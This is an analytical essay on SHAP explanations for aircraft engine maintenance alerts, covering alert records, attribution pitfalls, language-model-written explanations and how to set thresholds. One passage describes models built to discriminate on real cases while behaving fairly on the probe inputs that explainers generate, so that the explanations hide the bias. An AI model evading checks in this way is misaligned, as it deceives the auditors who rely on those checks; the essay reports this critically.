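Baptista, Goebel and Henriques (2022), in *Relation between prognostics predictor evaluation metrics and local interpretability SHAP values*, tested whether SHAP values match the qualities engineers already look for in a sensor, such as a reading that moves steadily in one direction as the engine wears. They used three models of increasing complexity and a standard data set of several hundred jet engines run to failure, apparently C-MAPSS. The SHAP values followed the engineers' measures closely, though not equally for all three models. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that the models relied on sensors an engineer might have chosen. It doesn't show that an engineer would handle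 an alert better after seeing the values.

A mechanic would also like to know where to look. Cohen, Huan and Ni (2023), in *Shapley-based Explainable AI for Clustering Applications in Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis*, used a later NASA data set with seven failure modes across five engine components. Their model predicts which component is failing and how long the engine has left. SHAP can then show which readings led the model to identify the fan rather than the compressor, which is more useful to the mechanic than knowing why a general score is high.

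Work on real flight data is rarer and tends to use other methods. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Exhaust Gas Temperature of Turbofan Engines*, Kefalas, de Santiago Rojo and colleagues (2022) used data from entire flights to find an equation that estimates exhaust gas temperature from other engine measurements, to within about 3°C. An engineer can compare the equation with engine physics without SHAP, but it predicts a temperature rather than a failure. *Data-Driven Predictive Maintenance for Aircraft Components Through Sparse Event Logs* predicts failures from real maintenance logs, but its abstract mentions no explanation method.

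Some of these authors hope that SHAP will improve trust or accountability, and Umarov (2025), in *Application of Predictive Maintenance Models for Aircraft Engine Reliability and Safety Enhancement*, states that it helps engineers accept AI-based diagnosis. Acceptance is a poor measure of accountability, since an engineer can accept a wrong alert. To test accountability directly, researchers could invent failures with known causes, such as a bad sensor, an outdated model, a threshold set too high or a careless dismissal. They could then give the files to two groups of investigators, one with the SHAP charts and one without, and count how often each group found the right cause. None of the SHAP studies described here set out to do this. According to *Do RUL explanations hold up?* (2026), researchers often don't check even the narrower question of whether the values reflect what the model does.

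Another option is to build a model that people can read directly. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (Henry, Dogga and colleagues, 2026) applies a model of 411 rules to a newer version of NASA's simulated data. The model uses sensor readings to estimate the health of each component, then damage, and finally the cycles left. Its error was 8.4 cycles on engines with several faults and 11.5 across all fault types. An investigator could follow the rules that produced a particular result, but someone would still have to judge whether the rules were good.

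Short rules may also suit the workshop better than Shapley charts. *A Neuro-Symbolic Explainer for Rare Events* (2024) compares the two for the air compressor unit of a metro train. The chart gives every input a positive or negative contribution to the model's output, while the rule for one air leak names a single reading above 1.5, which points to one valve. The rules identified the cause correctly in all three failures studied, but three failures on a train are weak evidence for aircraft.

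### What to store with each alert

An investigator can use an explanation only if somebody kept it. Since the FAA's circular has no list of what to keep for a machine-learning alert, an airline would have to draw up its own. For the invented engine, a sufficient record would look something like this:

| Item | Stored for the invented engine | Question it answers after an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | Temperature and vibration readings, with times and sensor numbers | Did the model receive a true picture of the engine? |
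| Model version | The exact version in use that morning, with its settings | Which model produced the score, and can investigators run it again? |
| Baseline | 0.10, and which engines it averages | What was this engine compared with? |
| Score | 0.70 | How abnormal did the engine look to the model that day? |
| Threshold | 0.60, who set it and when | Why did this score raise an alert, and who chose that limit? |
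| Explanation as displayed | Temperature +0.35, vibration +0.25, as they appeared on the screen | What did the reviewer know about the reasons for the alert? |
| Reviewer | Name, role and authorisation | Who made the decision, and was that person qualified to make it? |
| Disposition | Dismissed, with the time and the reason given | What did the reviewer decide, and why? |

Suppose the reviewer dismissed the alert and the engine failed a week later. If the vibration reading had been identical for forty flights, the sensor was probably stuck, and the investigator would question whoever maintained it. If the stored model gives 0.85 on the stored readings rather than the recorded score, either the record is wrong or the airline was running a different version of the model. If the investigator finds neither problem and the reviewer wrote "temperature sensor replaced yesterday", the investigator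 can ask whether that was a reasonable basis for dismissing the alert.

SHAP supplies only one of the eight items. It can help explain why the reviewer acted as they did, but the names of the people involved come from the rows for the threshold and the reviewer, and from the airline's records of who maintained the sensor and who approved the model. An airline that stored only the SHAP chart would have a record of the model's output but very little about anyone's decisions.

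Additivity provides a simple check, because the stored baseline and SHAP values should add up to the stored score, here 0.10 + 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.70. If they don't, the chart may belong to a different model version or engine. The readings could still be wrong even when the sum is correct.

The airline should keep a record of the explanation as displayed because it may differ from the full calculation. If the screen had room for only the largest contribution, the reviewer would see temperature but not vibration. Without that record, the investigator might later look at both values and wonder why the reviewer ignored the vibration.

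When the model misses a fault, there is no alert to attach a record to, so the airline needs to store the readings, model version, baseline, score and threshold every time the model runs. An investigator can later calculate SHAP values from these.

Chen and colleagues have built a similar system for milling machines, where the part that wears out is a cutting tool. For each prediction, their software stores the predicted state of wear, the model's confidence, the five most influential inputs and their recent trends, and the prediction of a second, independent model. If the two predictions differ, or the first model's confidence is below 85%, the software flags the case for human review. In one test, it flagged 9 of 10 errors, along with 31 correct predictions. The last field they describe is the recommended action, so an airline would have to add fields for the reviewer and the disposition.

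Their software sets one input at a time to its average and measures the change in the model's output, instead of using SHAP. This gives the same answer on every run, but the changes need not add up to the total difference in output. Removing one reading at a time from the invented engine would credit temperature with 0.50 and vibration with 0.40, a total of 0.90 for a difference of 0.60.

### Written advice from a language model

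A reviewer may prefer a written explanation to a bar chart, and several recent systems use a language model to write one. The evidence comes mainly from outside aviation. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) describes software for energy systems that sends the language model a list rather than the charts. The list contains the type of prediction model, the inputs with the highest SHAP values, whether each raised or lowered the prediction, and scores for how reliable the explanation is.

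A written explanation of SHAP output can be easier to use than the raw numbers. *NEURON* (2026), which describes a system for clinicians, measured how well each helps people make sense of a case. The raw output scored 0.27 and the written version 0.79. The written version covered about 94% of the total SHAP contribution, so it left out a little of what had influenced the model.

The text can contain worse errors than omissions. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) warns that a language model may reverse the sign of a SHAP value that seems counterintuitive, change a reading to match what would be expected, or add facts that the original model never used. For the invented engine, the text might describe the vibration as reassuring when it added 0.25 to the score, or cite a worn bearing, a plausible cause of vibration that appears nowhere in the SHAP output.

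Researchers have started to check for such errors automatically. In *How good is my story?* (2024), one language model writes the text from a table of SHAP values and another extracts the claims from that text. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) uses ordinary code to compare the extracted rank, sign and value of each input with the original table, then returns corrections. The comparison is reliable, but a language model still extracts the claims and may misread the text. Comparing the claims with the SHAP table also cannot detect a bad sensor.

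Chen and colleagues measured how much the language model's instructions matter by generating reports on 552 cases of tool wear. When the language model received only the predicted state and the confidence, the checking software could read 349 of its reports, and 228 of those contained claims about inputs or trends that the language model had no information about. When it received the full record, no report passed every check with a minimal prompt, but 550 passed with detailed instructions, and the software couldn't read the other two. Two other language models did about as well, with a single wrong number between them.

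This is good evidence that a language model can copy a record faithfully when the software has already set all the facts and the recommended action. But the record can still be wrong. When Chen and colleagues tested their wear model on a cutting tool it had not seen in training, its score on a standard accuracy measure fell from about 98% to 56%. A report that copied the record faithfully would repeat those errors in clear and confident prose.

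Three machining engineers, each with more than ten years' experience, also compared the language model's reports with those from two fixed templates that used no language model. They rated how confident each type of report would make them in deciding whether to replace the tool, giving the basic template 2.98 out of 5, a better-organised template 3.58 and the language model 3.92. Across the four qualities they rated, the better-organised template achieved between 59% and 77% of the language model's improvement over the basic template. The engineers did not know the true state of the tools, so their ratings measure how convincing they found the reports, not whether the reports led to correct decisions.

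For aircraft alerts, a good template may be a better choice than a language model. An airline can check every sentence the template can produce before anyone relies on it, and the same record will always give the same text. If the airline uses a language model instead, it needs to add to the alert record the text the reviewer read, the model's version, its instructions and the data it received. Otherwise, if the text wrongly described the vibration as reassuring, an investigator might see only a correct SHAP table showing that vibration raised the score, and fault the reviewer for ignoring it.

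## Checking whether the explanation can be trusted

An investigator who opens the record of the failed engine will find the SHAP chart, with temperature at +0.35 and vibration at +0.25. The chart is evidence of how the model responded to those two readings, though even that depends on how the supplier set up SHAP. To conclude that the chart gives the reason the engine failed, the investigator would also need evidence that the model is right about engines and that heat or vibration was the trouble with this one, which SHAP does not provide.

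### The model, the machine and the cause

An assessor can check a claim about the model on a computer by changing the readings and seeing whether the score moves as the chart suggests.

The model's accuracy has to be checked against what happens to real engines. Suppose the supplier trained it mostly on engines from a desert airline, which ran hot and also failed early because of sand. The model might learn to treat heat as a sign of early failure. For a hot engine in Norway, SHAP would correctly show that temperature raised the score, but the score could still be wrong.

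A SHAP chart for a score like the invented engine's explains only why the engine looked unusual, so finding the cause takes further work. Pashami and colleagues divide diagnosis into four steps: noticing unusual behaviour, deciding whether it amounts to a fault, finding the faulty component, and estimating the fault's severity. They treat why the fault arose as a separate question. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey methods that divide a model's output among its inputs. They warn that most of these methods measure association relative to a chosen set of comparison cases, and that the results are causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state and data rarely satisfy.

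### A second temperature probe

Suppose the invented engine has a second exhaust-gas probe that always gives the same reading as the first. The engine and its score of 0.70 are unchanged. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) works out what happens to the Shapley values when an input has an exact duplicate. It uses the conditional version of SHAP, which calculates the expected score given the readings included so far. Once one probe's reading is included, the other adds nothing.

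The three readings can be revealed in six orders. The expected scores are the same as before: 0.10 with nothing known, 0.30 with temperature from either probe, 0.20 with vibration and 0.70 with both kinds of reading.

| Order | Vibration adds | Probe A adds | Probe B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration, A, B | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Vibration, B, A | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| A, vibration, B | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
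| B, vibration, A | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 |
| A, B, vibration | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| B, A, vibration | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 |
| **Average** | **0.30** | **0.15** | **0.15** |

With one probe, temperature has the longest bar. With two, vibration has the longest bar, twice as long as either probe's. The two probes' values add up to 0.30, less than temperature's original 0.35. Temperature's total falls because vibration adds more to the score when it comes after temperature, and vibration now comes first in only a third of the orders instead of half. Nine identical probes would raise vibration to 0.37 and leave each probe with less than 0.03.

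Suppose the airline's procedure is to start with the top-ranked sensor. If the chart shows one probe, the mechanic inspects the engine's hot section with a camera. If it shows two, the mechanic checks the bearings and rotor balance first. If the problem is a cracked turbine blade, the mechanic may find nothing in the second case, and the reviewer may close the alert.

An investigator might then fault the reviewer for neglecting the temperature, even though the chart had ranked each temperature probe well below vibration. The ranking changed because someone decided to list the second probe as a separate input. A software engineer at the supplier may have made that decision without thinking of it as a safety matter, and perhaps nobody wrote it down.

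Under the conditional version, probe B would receive 0.15 even if the model read only probe A, so an investigator could end up questioning the mechanic who maintained a sensor that had no influence on the alert. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this effect in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. They trained a model to predict which people would die within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index to the explanation, the conditional version gave it credit because it correlates with inputs that the model did use, although the model had never used body mass index itself.

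The other main version, interventional SHAP, fills in the unknown readings from other engines without regard to the known ones. An input that the model ignores therefore always receives a score of zero. But the software runs the model on combinations that cannot occur, such as one probe reading hot while its twin reads normal. Kumar and colleagues point out that a model has learned little about such cases, so the explanation partly reflects how the model behaves where it had no training data.

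Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and others built models that discriminated illegally on real cases but behaved differently on the artificial cases that KernelSHAP generates, so the explanations looked fair. A dishonest supplier that writes both the model and the explanation module could do the same.

The debate over the two versions was still open when *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) appeared. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) offers a compromise that splits each value into a part from the model and a part from the relations between inputs. If the model doesn't use probe B, the whole 0.15 should fall in the second part, which would spare its mechanic.

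### The choice of baseline

Changing the baseline can reverse the ranking as well as shrink the total that SHAP divides. For example, the supplier might compare the invented engine with one probe only with engines that run equally hot but have the usual spread of vibration. The baseline would then be 0.30, the score expected when only the temperature is known. Because the engines all run equally hot, SHAP would attribute the whole difference from the baseline to vibration.

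| Engines in the baseline | Baseline | Temperature | Vibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet | 0.10 | +0.35 | +0.25 |
| Engines that run equally hot | 0.30 | 0 | +0.40 |
| Engines that vibrate equally | 0.20 | +0.50 | 0 |

All three rows are correct, and each adds up to 0.70, so all three would pass the additivity check. If most of the airline's engines are old and run hot, the second row may be the most useful to a reviewer because it shows what makes this engine different from the others. The danger is that a reviewer reads one row while thinking of another. An investigator also has to judge the reviewer by the baseline on the screen at the time, not by one chosen afterwards because it points to the part that failed.

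### Disagreement between methods

Other explanation methods make different choices, and they often rank the same inputs differently. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5. A correlation of 1 means two methods put the inputs in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. Given this result, the agreement between SHAP and LIME on the same two readings in the landing-gear example looks like weak reassurance.

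Sarpong and Commey think it is usually a mistake to ask which method is correct, because each one answers a slightly different question. They think a study should report the method's assumptions along with its result. This is good advice for researchers, but a supplier that can choose between several respectable methods after an accident can pick the one that makes its model look best. The airline could prevent this by specifying the method and its settings in the contract and storing them with each alert.

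Even when SHAP and LIME agree, a faulty sensor may have misled both.

### Formal limits on attribution

Several mathematicians and computer scientists have tried to prove how much SHAP values can reveal. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider someone who sees only these values and wants to know how the model behaves near the case at hand. For the invented engine, that person might ask whether slightly more vibration would raise or lower the score.

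Their main theorem covers any method with two properties. Completeness is another name for additivity. Linearity means that if a model merely adds up separate functions of each input, each input receives what its own function would have given it alone. Call the chance of recognising a model whose score rises with vibration the specificity, and the chance of recognising one whose score falls the sensitivity, each measured on the least favourable model. Then

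$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin achieves exactly 1. So in the worst case the SHAP values give no help at all with this question.

The reason is easiest to see with a single input, where the SHAP value is the engine's score minus the baseline. This measures how far the engine's score is above the fleet's, but not whether the score would rise or fall with more vibration. If the score rises with vibration to a peak and then falls, an engine just past the peak has a large positive SHAP value, although more vibration would lower its score. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the engine and any SHAP value, some model has both.

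The theorem applies only to models flexible enough to bend in this way, which includes neural networks of reasonable size but not simple linear models. Because a worst case may be rare, Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For one family of simple curves, the sign of the SHAP value gave the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets and changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP was close to random guessing, both on whether raising an input would raise the output and on whether the input mattered much.

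Their remedy is to run the model many times with altered inputs and examine the outputs. An investigator who has the stored model can lower the vibration reading by 10% and see whether the 0.70 changes, and by how much, which answers this particular question without SHAP.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) show in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* that even exact Shapley values can give credit to an irrelevant input and none to a relevant one. They count an input as relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of inputs that guarantees the model's output.

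Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, give an example small enough to work through by hand. Rescaled to keep the outputs between 0 and 1, the example is a model with two on-off inputs. If the first is on, the output is 0.50 whether the second is on or off. If the first is off, the output is 0.60 with the second on and 0.20 with it off. The case to explain has both inputs on, and all four combinations are equally likely, so the baseline is 0.45.

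Revealing the first input alone raises the expected output from 0.45 to 0.50, and revealing the second alone raises it to 0.55. The first input therefore adds 0.05 when revealed before the second and subtracts 0.05 when revealed after it, for an average of zero. The second adds 0.10 when revealed before the first and nothing when revealed after it, for an average of 0.05. SHAP therefore attributes the whole increase to the second input, although the first being on was enough to determine the output.

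Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* whether an explanation narrows down which models could have produced it. SHAP does not do this for decision trees in general without further conditions. A reviewer may therefore have exact TreeSHAP values and still be unable to rule out trees that behave quite differently.

### What SHAP's defenders reply

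Chen, Janizek and colleagues, who include SHAP's creators Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, argue that what critics call a flaw is a choice between two versions of SHAP. They say the interventional version is true to the model and the conditional version is true to the data, so people should pick the one that suits their purpose.

Two experiments compared interventional and conditional SHAP rankings. The first used data on personal loans and changed each applicant's inputs to the average, starting with the highest-ranked. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much faster. The second used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking found more of the 40.

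If this carries over to aircraft, an investigator asking why the software raised an alert needs the interventional version, while an engineer looking for signs of a physical problem may prefer the conditional one. The reviewer, who has only one chart, would need to know which version it shows. The argument also dates from 2020, before Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, so it covers only earlier criticisms.

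Another reply is that relevance and Shapley values measure different things, so a mismatch between them proves nothing. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) notes this objection and responds that people have long justified Shapley values by claiming that an input with no influence receives zero. The objection is mathematically fair, since the second input in the example does affect the output in other cases. But a reviewer who sees a long bar for a reading on one engine's chart will probably assume that the reading mattered for that engine.

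It is also hard to know how often such failures occur in practice. Huang and Marques-Silva assume that inputs are independent and that every value is equally likely, but neither is true of engine readings. Their method enumerates whole functions, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) acknowledges that this does not scale beyond a few inputs. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) nevertheless predicts that using Shapley values in high-risk fields will "inevitably" lead people to overlook important inputs. Small constructed models cannot support such a strong claim. By 2025, Marques-Silva and colleagues had blamed the failures on how SHAP defines the expected score rather than on Shapley's formula, and had proposed a corrected definition.

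### Tests on simulated engines

For aircraft engines, the fullest test with published figures is *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)*. The study trained a neural network on NASA's newer simulated data to predict how many cycles an engine had left, with a typical error of about 10 cycles. It then applied five explanation methods to 256 samples, each with 20 series of readings over 160 time steps.

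SHAP and LIME hide some readings and put other values in their place. The study tested five kinds of replacement, including zero, random noise and the average of the hidden stretch. Zero was the data set's average because the study had rescaled every reading. Three of the study's measures are most relevant to accountability. Repeatability shows whether the same sample gets the same explanation twice. Stability is a correlation that is high when similar samples get similar explanations. Selectivity is higher when removing the top-ranked readings quickly makes the prediction worse.

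| Method | Repeatability | Stability | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, filled with random noise | 0.00 | 0.03–0.04 | 0.58 |
| SHAP, filled with zero | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| LIME, filled with zero | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Saliency map | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.45 |

Grad-CAM and saliency maps both use the network's gradients, which measure how strongly its output responds to small changes, so neither works with every type of model. The study concludes that Grad-CAM is the most robust of the five. But it tried many more settings for Grad-CAM than for SHAP and reports the best, which probably inflates Grad-CAM's result. Another of its measures is whether a top-ranked reading drops in the ranking once the tester overwrites it. On that measure, SHAP with zero as the fill value scored 0.76 and Grad-CAM only 0.44.

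The difference between the two SHAP rows matters more for an airline than the comparison between methods. When SHAP filled with noise, no sample received the same explanation twice. Filling with each stretch's average also gave a repeatability of zero, which is odd because that involves no random draw. Filling with zero made SHAP repeatable, but its stability was still low, at 0.23. Two engines in nearly the same condition could therefore get noticeably different charts, and reviewers who followed those charts could make different decisions.

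*Do RUL explanations hold up?* runs similar tests on three kinds of neural network, using the older C-MAPSS data. It checks whether deleting the highlighted readings changes the prediction and whether a little sensor noise scrambles the ranking. Such tests only compare the explanation with the model, so a method could pass all of them even if the model is wrong about engines.

### Checks an assessor can run

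Before an airline relies on an explanation module, an assessor could recalculate the explanations for a few hundred past alerts using two or three other reasonable baselines. If the top-ranked sensor changes for a third of the alerts, the airline should not write a procedure that tells mechanics to start with the top-ranked sensor. Repeating the calculation with the same settings would show how much of the change is sampling noise.

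Correlated sensors need to be grouped. *groupShapley* (2021) provides a method and software for giving one value to a group of inputs. If the assessor puts the two temperature probes in one group, the calculation for the invented engine goes back to two players, and the chart again shows 0.35 and 0.25. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) supports grouping with a theoretical result that values for single inputs fail on very simple functions with just one group of correlated inputs, whereas values for groups can succeed.

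Sensors are harder to group when they are not exact duplicates. NASA's newer engine data include five temperatures and seven pressures from different points in the engine, and many of these rise and fall together without being identical, so someone has to decide which belong in the same group. The airline should make that decision before it uses the module, because an investigator who regroups the sensors afterwards can change the ranking.

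The assessor can test whether explanations point to the right part by simulating faults with known causes, ideally in pairs. For example, one simulated engine has a worn bearing that makes it vibrate, and another is healthy but has a vibration sensor that reads too high. If both charts show the same long bar for vibration, the module cannot distinguish a bad engine from a bad sensor, and reviewers should know that. The simulation also needs realistic physics. A real bearing fault may warm the oil as well, and an assessor who only adds vibration to old recordings would miss this.

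Comparing explanations with workshop findings is the only one of these checks that uses the faults actually found in parts. For each engine that comes in, the assessor compares the highest-ranked sensors with what the mechanics found. The results need a baseline, because if 70% of removals involve the compressor, a module that always pointed to the compressor would be right 70% of the time. The sample should also include engines that raised no alert. Serious failures are rare, so a single airline might need years to collect enough cases, and pooling results across airlines would help.

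### Alternatives to SHAP

An airline could avoid some of these problems by using a model that people can read directly. The usual objection is that such models are less accurate. *Cost-Efficiency and Cost-Effectiveness of XAI in Predictive Maintenance* (Hughes, Perinpanayagam and Ball, 2025) cites figures from an earlier comparison on an internal combustion engine. For one type of fault, 99.86% of a neural network's alerts were correct, compared with 64.7% of a transparent linear model's, or about one false alert in 700 compared with more than one in three.

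Hughes and colleagues ask how much an explanation would have to save to make up for this. If every alert leads to maintenance, a model pays for itself only when

$$\frac{m}{f} < \frac{TP}{TP + FP}$$

where *m* is the cost of maintenance, *f* is the cost of a failure, *TP* is the number of correct alerts and *FP* the number of false ones. By this measure, the linear model matches the network if its explanations cut maintenance costs by about 35%, for example because mechanics find the fault sooner.

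They also simulated 300 components, giving an explainable model larger errors than its rival. When maintenance cost half as much as a failure, explanations had to cut maintenance costs by 37% for the explainable model to match its rival's total cost. When maintenance cost less than 22% as much as a failure, the explainable model remained more expensive even if explanations made maintenance free. Missed faults then make up most of the total cost, and knowing why other alerts occurred does not reduce them.

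This is awkward for aviation, where an engine failure can cost far more than an inspection. But the 22% depends on errors that the researchers chose, so it does not show how much accuracy a good interpretable model would lose. The calculation also ignores the value of being able to establish afterwards who made a mistake. Henry and colleagues' results with readable rules suggest that the loss of accuracy may be small. *Multi-Model Methods for Explainable Predictive Maintenance of Aeronautical Systems*, a thesis, combines several simpler models so that an analyst can see how they interact, and claims both accuracy and transparency on benchmarks and industrial cases.

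Physics-based models are more closely tied to how the machine works. For example, an engineer calculates how hot the exhaust should be at a given thrust and altitude, and the system raises an alert when the measured temperature is too far above that. The explanation is the temperature difference, which an investigator can recalculate without the supplier's help. Pashami and colleagues credit such methods with high reliability and safety but say that they require a lot of skilled labour. Methods that learn from data cost less to develop but often lack performance guarantees, so most working systems combine the two. A physics-based model can also miss a type of failure that its designers did not anticipate.

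Counterfactual explanations describe what would have had to be different for the model's output to change. They leave the model as it is, so they don't reduce its accuracy. For the invented engine, a normal value for either reading would usually have kept the score below the threshold. From this, the reviewer can see that the alert depended on both readings together, which the SHAP chart did not show.

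Counterfactual explanations share some of SHAP's weaknesses. If the engine has two temperature probes, the software might lower one reading and leave the other high, which describes an engine that cannot exist. Günther and colleagues prove that they are also uninformative about smooth models in general, because knowing one change that would clear the alert reveals little about the rest of the model.

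## Setting thresholds and reviewing each alert

Whoever sets the threshold also decides, in effect, how many failing engines will raise no alert. In an invented example, an airline's fleet makes 100,000 flights in a year, and on 20 of them an engine has a developing fault. At the original threshold, the model detects 90% of the faults and raises a false alert on 0.5% of the flights without a fault. At a stricter threshold, it detects 70% of the faults and raises a false alert on 0.1% of the flights without one.

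| | Original threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts on failing engines | 18 | 14 |
| False alerts | about 500 | about 100 |
| Missed faults | 2 | 6 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 1 in 29 | 1 in 8 |
| Review time at 15 minutes per alert | about 130 hours | about 29 hours |

Healthy flights outnumber faulty ones by about 5,000 to 1, so most alerts are false at either threshold, even though the model flags only a small fraction of healthy flights.

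The stricter threshold avoids about 400 false alerts but misses four more faults, or one for every 100 false alerts avoided. Ignoring repair costs, it saves money only if a missed fault costs less than 100 times as much as a false alert. If a false alert costs £500 in staff time, the break-even cost of a missed fault is £50,000. A failed cabin fan might cost less than that, but an engine failure in flight would cost far more.

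The detection rates are also less certain than they look. If the supplier tested the model on 20 past faults and it detected 18, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

### Recording the choice of threshold

Someone accepted that there would be about four extra engines, without choosing which ones. That person might be a data scientist at the supplier who had heard complaints about false alerts, or an airline manager who was short of reviewers. If the threshold rose from 0.60 to 0.75, the invented engine, which scored 0.70, would raise no alert. An investigator would find that the model had worked as intended and that the engine had no reviewer or disposition.

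The alert record described earlier includes the threshold, who set it and when. But a threshold of 0.75 doesn't show whether the person who set it expected six missed faults instead of two, or considered missed faults at all. An airline therefore needs a separate document for each threshold change, with the expected number of missed faults and false alerts, the data behind those estimates, the assumed consequences of a miss and the alternatives. A manager at the airline should sign it, because the airline is responsible for the aircraft's airworthiness.

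Three Boeing engineers, Sindewald, Latini and Rice, recommend something similar in *Alert Lifecycle and Best Practices for Predictive Maintenance Alert Lifecycle Management*. They want the team developing an alert to set a minimum performance for it, based on cost, before the main data work begins. This makes it harder to lower the target later to match what the model achieved. But the minimum depends on whose losses the team counts. The airline pays for every false alert, but a missed fault can also harm passengers.

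### A procedure for reviewing an alert

One workable procedure for the invented engine would start by giving the alert to a named reviewer, with a named deputy for nights and holidays. Sindewald and colleagues note that the same alert can be valuable to a predictive maintenance engineer and much less useful to a maintenance controller. A controller who has to dispatch the aircraft in forty minutes has a reason to dismiss a warning about a fault that may be weeks off. The airline should therefore assign the decision to a particular role rather than to whoever opens the message first.

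The reviewer should look at the readings before the SHAP chart. If the exhaust temperature rose on both of the aircraft's engines, the cause may be something they shared on that flight, such as the weather. If the temperature jumped between two flights, the reviewer should check whether a mechanic had just replaced the sensor. These checks mostly use the same readings as the model, so the reviewer also needs other evidence, such as metal in the oil, a pilot's report or a camera inspection. The chart can then help the reviewer see which inputs led the model to raise the alert.

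The time limit for review should depend on how quickly the fault could develop. According to Sindewald and colleagues, recordings of entire flights typically take one to two days to reach the ground and be processed. Suppose the fastest credible fault takes ten days from first sign to failure, the data take two days to arrive, and the airline needs three days to find parts and hangar space. That leaves five days, so a cautious airline might give the reviewer two days.

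If the reviewer has not decided by then, the alert should go to a senior engineer. If the senior engineer doesn't decide in time either, the airline should inspect the engine. Alerts in Boeing's workflow can expire, which in effect dismisses them without anyone having decided to. A decision to keep watching can also end in a dismissal that nobody decided on, unless it has an end point, such as ten more flights, and a limit that triggers an inspection, such as a score of 0.80.

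A second person should review dismissals, because dismissal is the only decision after which nobody looks at the engine again. The FAA already requires a second person to inspect the most important maintenance work. Suppose reviewers wrongly dismiss one in five alerts on failing engines. At the original threshold, a single reviewer would dismiss an average of 3.6 of the 18. A second reviewer who made independent mistakes at the same rate would reduce this to 0.7. If the second reviewer reads the first one's reasons, looks at the same chart and agrees nine times out of ten, the figure falls only to 3.2. The second reviewer should therefore look at the readings before seeing the first reviewer's opinion.

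If reviewers dismiss nearly all of the 500 false alerts, a 15-minute second opinion on each dismissal adds about 125 hours of work a year. The airline could instead require second opinions only for parts whose failure would be serious, but it should make that choice openly and record it with the threshold.

A reviewer who dismisses an alert should record a reason that another person can check. An investigator can compare "Temperature sensor replaced yesterday, new sensor reads normal" with the maintenance log, whereas "False alert" only restates the decision. The record should also include how many other alerts the reviewer had open at the time, because an investigator may judge a dismissal made after two minutes differently if forty other alerts were waiting.

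### Boeing's measures of alert use

Boeing leaves the decision on each alert to the airline. It says it tracks how customers respond, and has changed the logic and frequency of alerts and tuned them to customers' preferences to reduce clutter. This may well make the alerts more useful. But tuning alerts to a customer's preferences can also change the number of missed faults, so the airline should ask how many to expect before it accepts the change.

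Sindewald and colleagues measure the alert rate, which is the number of alerts per flight, and the utilisation rate, which is the number of alerts per flight that airlines act on. They allow each new alert a "burn-in" period before formal measurement, because airlines may not act on it straight away. Engineers then adjust the alert as feedback arrives, and measure its effectiveness once its use has settled down.

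Boeing's catalogue contains thousands of alerts, so checking every one against workshop findings would take a lot of work. Sindewald and colleagues propose first sorting the alerts by how customers respond to them. After allowing for problems such as missing data or a shortage of parts, they treat an alert that airlines often reject or allow to expire as a poor performer, and one that airlines accept and complete as a good one. Engineers then calculate precision (the share of alerts that are true) and recall (the share of faults detected) for the worst performers.

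This saves effort but can make the wrong threshold look better. Suppose the invented airline's reviewers are perfect and act only on true alerts. At the original threshold they act on 18 of 518 alerts, or 3.5%, and at the stricter one on 14 of 114, or 12%. The stricter threshold scores higher on the first sorting although it misses three times as many faults. An alert that airlines like could also miss many faults for years without anyone calculating its recall.

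The measure also depends on how carefully the reviewers work. A bad alert can look good because reviewers accept everything, or a useful one can look bad because they have stopped reading alerts. Boeing distinguishes use from effectiveness in its newsletter, and says it wants to confirm that the condition has gone away after an airline acts on an alert. That is a better test, but it leaves out alerts that reviewers dismissed and faults that didn't raise an alert. Sindewald and colleagues have not yet published figures from their framework.

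Boeing also suppresses some alerts. On the 737 MAX, a valve that controls cooling air for the engine's bleed system had an actuator seal that tended to tear, so Boeing developed alerts for this. The supplier then modified the valve. The alerts are obsolete on modified valves, so Boeing is turning them off for airlines that report having made the change. If an airline wrongly reported an old valve as modified, a tearing seal might raise no alert. The threshold would look unchanged, so an investigator would need the airline's report to Boeing.

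### False alerts and alert fatigue

Published claims about false alerts are hard to compare. Honeywell's *Moving beyond the hype of predictive maintenance* claims 99% "predictive accuracy" for the company's own service for auxiliary power units, the small engines that supply an aircraft with power on the ground. If accuracy meant the share of flights classified correctly, a model that never raised an alert would score 99.98% on the invented fleet. Honeywell also claims a no-fault-found rate of 1.5%. This rate usually covers parts that mechanics removed and found healthy, so it would exclude false alerts that a reviewer dismissed.

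Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems*, from October 2026, describes repair organisations as adapting their strategies to weigh accuracy against risk.

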